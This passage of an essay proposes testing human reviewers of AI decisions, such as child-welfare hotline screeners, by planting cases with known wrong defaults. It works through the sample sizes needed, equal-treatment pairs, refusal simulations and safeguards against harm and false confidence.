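Many airlines also put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights, in a programme called the Line Operations Safety Audit. The observers record the crew's errors and how the crew deals with them. Crews can refuse an observer, the records don't name crew members, and the airline can't use the records to discipline anyone. Pilots presumably fly more carefully with an observer behind them, but the observer can see mistakes that no tester would think to plant.

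### Wrong AI outputs

The same method works for people who check AI. Anthropic used it in an experiment on its coding agent, in which testers refused only 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands. On DiagnosUs, the platform for labelling medical images, people already work through images with known answers alongside new ones. For public services, the EDPS checklist includes accuracy on planted anomalies. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organisations, recommends giving reviewers outputs that are known to be wrong, monthly or quarterly depending on the risk. It adds that hidden checks are more reliable than announced ones but harder to run, and gives no results from an organisation that has tried them.

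### A programme for a child-welfare hotline

The call screener from the opening section sees a risk score for a family and sometimes a default decision. Suppose her hotline has 20 screeners and handles about 80 real reports a day. The agency adds three invented reports a day, submitted in writing to keep the phone lines free.

**Care.** The agency builds each report from an old case, with the identifying details changed, and gives half of them a wrong default. In some of these, the allegation falls outside the legal definition of abuse, but the screen shows "high-risk protocol". In others, the tool has missed an earlier injury, as Allegheny's faulty database queries could have done, and the screen shows "low-risk protocol". The evidence that the default is wrong is in the caller's account or the records. Supervisors decide on overrides, so the screener passes by asking for one and giving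 a reason from the file. In the other half of the reports, the default is correct, and she passes by keeping it.

**Equal treatment.** Each report has two versions, which differ only in the family's recorded ethnicity and in the names and addresses. The same screener gets both, months apart, and the names and addresses are changed so that she doesn't recognise the case. The tool's score must be the same in both, or the agency would be testing the tool as well as the screener. Stating ethnicity in the usual field is better than hinting at it with a surname, which can also suggest class or religion.

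**Refusal and reporting.** Once a year, each screener takes part in a simulation. An actor playing a manager says the backlog is embarrassing the county and tells the screener to confirm every low-risk default without opening the records. The screener should refuse and report the instruction. The agency should score refusal and reporting separately, because a screener who quietly ignores a bad order leaves it in force for the other screeners. The actor should also give some proper but unwelcome instructions, so that nobody can pass by refusing everything.

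A false order during real work would be a more realistic test. In an experiment published in 1966 by Charles Hofling and colleagues, an unknown "doctor" telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug. Twenty-one were about to do it when an observer stopped them, although most nurses who only heard the situation described said they would have refused. In a 1977 study with a familiar drug and colleagues to consult, only two of 18 nurses were ready to obey. Knowledge and support therefore seem to make refusal much easier. But false orders would teach an agency's staff to doubt real ones, and someone might apply a false order to a real family before anyone could intervene. The simulation is safer, but it is a better test of whether screeners know how to refuse than of whether they would dare to.

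When a screener fails any of these tests, the agency needs to find out why. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, describes six dimensions of human control developed in NATO research, including having enough time to decide, understanding the situation and being able to change what the system does. If the screener had four minutes to read a file that takes ten, the agency should change the workload before it retrains her.

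The TSA asks its testers to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or not taking the procedure seriously. GAO found that testers chose one of these far more often than the others, and some told auditors they chose it by default after ruling out the other two. A hotline could do better by asking its screener, soon after the test and without threat of punishment, what she had noticed and what she believed.

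### How many planted cases it takes

If an operator's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n planted errors in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An operator who catches all ten errors in a test may be excellent, but could plausibly still miss as many as about 26 percent of errors overall.

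| Planted errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate | Chance that an operator who misses 2% catches them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 20 | 14% | 67% |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 30% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 0.2% |

An agency that wants to show that a screener misses fewer than 5 percent of errors needs 59 catches in a row. But even a screener who misses only 2 percent, well within the standard, would fail that test 70 percent of the time. Allowing one miss raises the number of cases to 93, and the same screener would still fail more than half the time.

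**Individuals.** Each screener would see about 27 wrong defaults a year, so reaching 59 would take more than two years, and the county might well have changed the model by then. The agency therefore can't certify individual screeners this way, but it can detect serious problems much sooner, because a screener who misses five out of ten wrong defaults almost certainly has a true miss rate above 20 percent.

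Even then, the agency should expect false alarms. Suppose that all 20 screeners miss 10 percent of errors and the agency flags anyone who misses three or more out of ten. It has a 77 percent chance of flagging at least one of them. If it flags only screeners who again miss three or more on ten new cases, the chance falls to about 9 percent.

The office as a whole would collect 59 results in about six weeks and 299 in under seven months. If the screeners caught all 299 errors, their average miss rate would probably be below 1 percent. That average could still hide a weak screener, since someone who misses 10 percent of errors has a 21 percent chance of catching 15 in a row. The agency also needs many different errors, because giving everyone the same 15 files would produce about 300 results but show only how the team handles those 15 errors.

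Equal treatment is also easier to test across a team than for a single screener. Suppose that the two versions of a case lead to different decisions in 10 percent of pairs, and that three-quarters of those differences go against the same group. The agency would need about 310 pairs, or about seven months of testing, for an 80 percent chance of detecting this. A single screener would complete only about 27 pairs a year, and the two or three with different decisions would be too few to show a pattern. Giving the two versions to different screeners would keep anyone from recognising a case, but simply comparing how often each version led to an investigation would take about 3,100 reports instead of 620, because screeners and cases differ in many other ways.

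**Rare, grave errors.** Suppose that one default in 5,000 is wrong in a way that leaves a child in immediate danger. The hotline would see about six of these a year. To show that screeners miss fewer than 1 percent of them, the agency would have to plant 299, about 50 years' worth. Planting that many in a year would also make the error familiar, so screeners would probably catch more of them than they would if it were still rare. Testing therefore can't show that the screeners are a sufficient safeguard against errors like this. The agency should add a check that doesn't depend on one person's attention, such as software that blocks a low-risk default whenever the caller reports a serious injury to a baby.

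### Objections and safeguards

People who expect tests may behave better than usual. This matters less if they can't tell planted cases from real ones, because they then have to be careful with every case, which benefits the families. But the results show how staff behave when they expect tests, so an agency that stops testing can't assume they will stay as careful. The TSA's experience suggests using testers from outside the office, varying the time and form of the tests, and discarding results from anyone who has seen the same item before. The Council on Foreign Relations also argues that tests for weaknesses should be independent. The hotline could ask screeners at the end of each month which reports they thought were invented. If they name real reports as often as planted ones, they can't tell the two apart.

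Planted errors may also be too easy, too hard or just odd. The best source is the AI's own past mistakes, which a hotline can collect from appeals, corrected records and cases that went badly. Errors that somebody noticed are probably easier to spot than those nobody did, so experienced staff should add some harder ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when average scores approach 90 percent. They also suggest preparing complete images of bags in advance, instead of adding an item to the image of a passenger's bag, so that somebody can check them for flaws first. Somebody can check a complete invented case file in the same way.

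A test can do real damage if somebody acts on a planted error. At the hotline, the software should hold each invented report after the screener decides, so that it never reaches an investigator. A hospital should use old scans and keep the test results out of patients' records. Software that plants a dangerous command must block it whatever the user answers. Tests also take time from real cases. If each invented report takes 20 minutes, three a day take an hour of the hotline's staff time.

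Feedback can also give operators false confidence. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who learn there was no false item in a bag may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A screener who gets a message immediately after each planted report could likewise take silence to mean that she had decided a real report correctly. It would be better to give her the results at the end of the shift, which is still soon enough that she doesn't go home worrying about an invented child.

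The objection from consent is harder to answer, because a covert test deceives people who are doing their jobs. Staff can agree to a programme without knowing when each test will come, but an employee who would lose her job by objecting has not consented very freely. The agency should therefore negotiate the programme with staff representatives, publish its rules, show people their own results and test managers too. It should not discipline anyone on the basis of a few planted cases, both because the sample is too small to judge a person by and because doing so would be unkind. Airlines gave up the power to punish in exchange for seeing how pilots normally fly. An agency could make the same bargain for most errors and investigate evidence of deliberate misuse separately.

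Finally, if operators are graded only on the errors they catch, they can pass by objecting to everything. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had no usable record of false alarms, so an officer who stopped every bag would have got a perfect score. The hotline's test includes correct defaults, which prevent a screener from passing this way as long as mistaken override requests lower the score. A target for the override rate could make the problem worse. ThinkTech suggests that a rate consistently below 5 percent may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but if the AI is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, an operator told to reach 5 percent would have to override correct decisions.

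### Norms that planted cases can't test

Planted cases test how people handle the work they are given. They would not catch a screener who looks up a neighbour's file out of curiosity, though an access log might. A made-up written report can't test whether a screener listens patiently to a frightened caller. A supervisor could judge that from recordings, but two supervisors might well disagree about what counts as patient.

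Testers also can't plant kinds of errors they haven't thought of, and a screener's alertness might matter most for those. The agency could still test the norm of reporting a pattern by putting the same fault into several reports in one week and seeing whether anyone realises that the tool is broken.

Planted cases also can't test whether staff will refuse an improper order when refusing could hurt them. A screener may refuse the actor in the simulation and obey her real manager a month later, because the real manager decides on her promotion. The agency can learn something from the real reports staff make of improper instructions, and from what happened to the people who made them. If nobody has made such a report in five years, managers may be behaving well or staff may be afraid to speak up, and planted cases can't show which.
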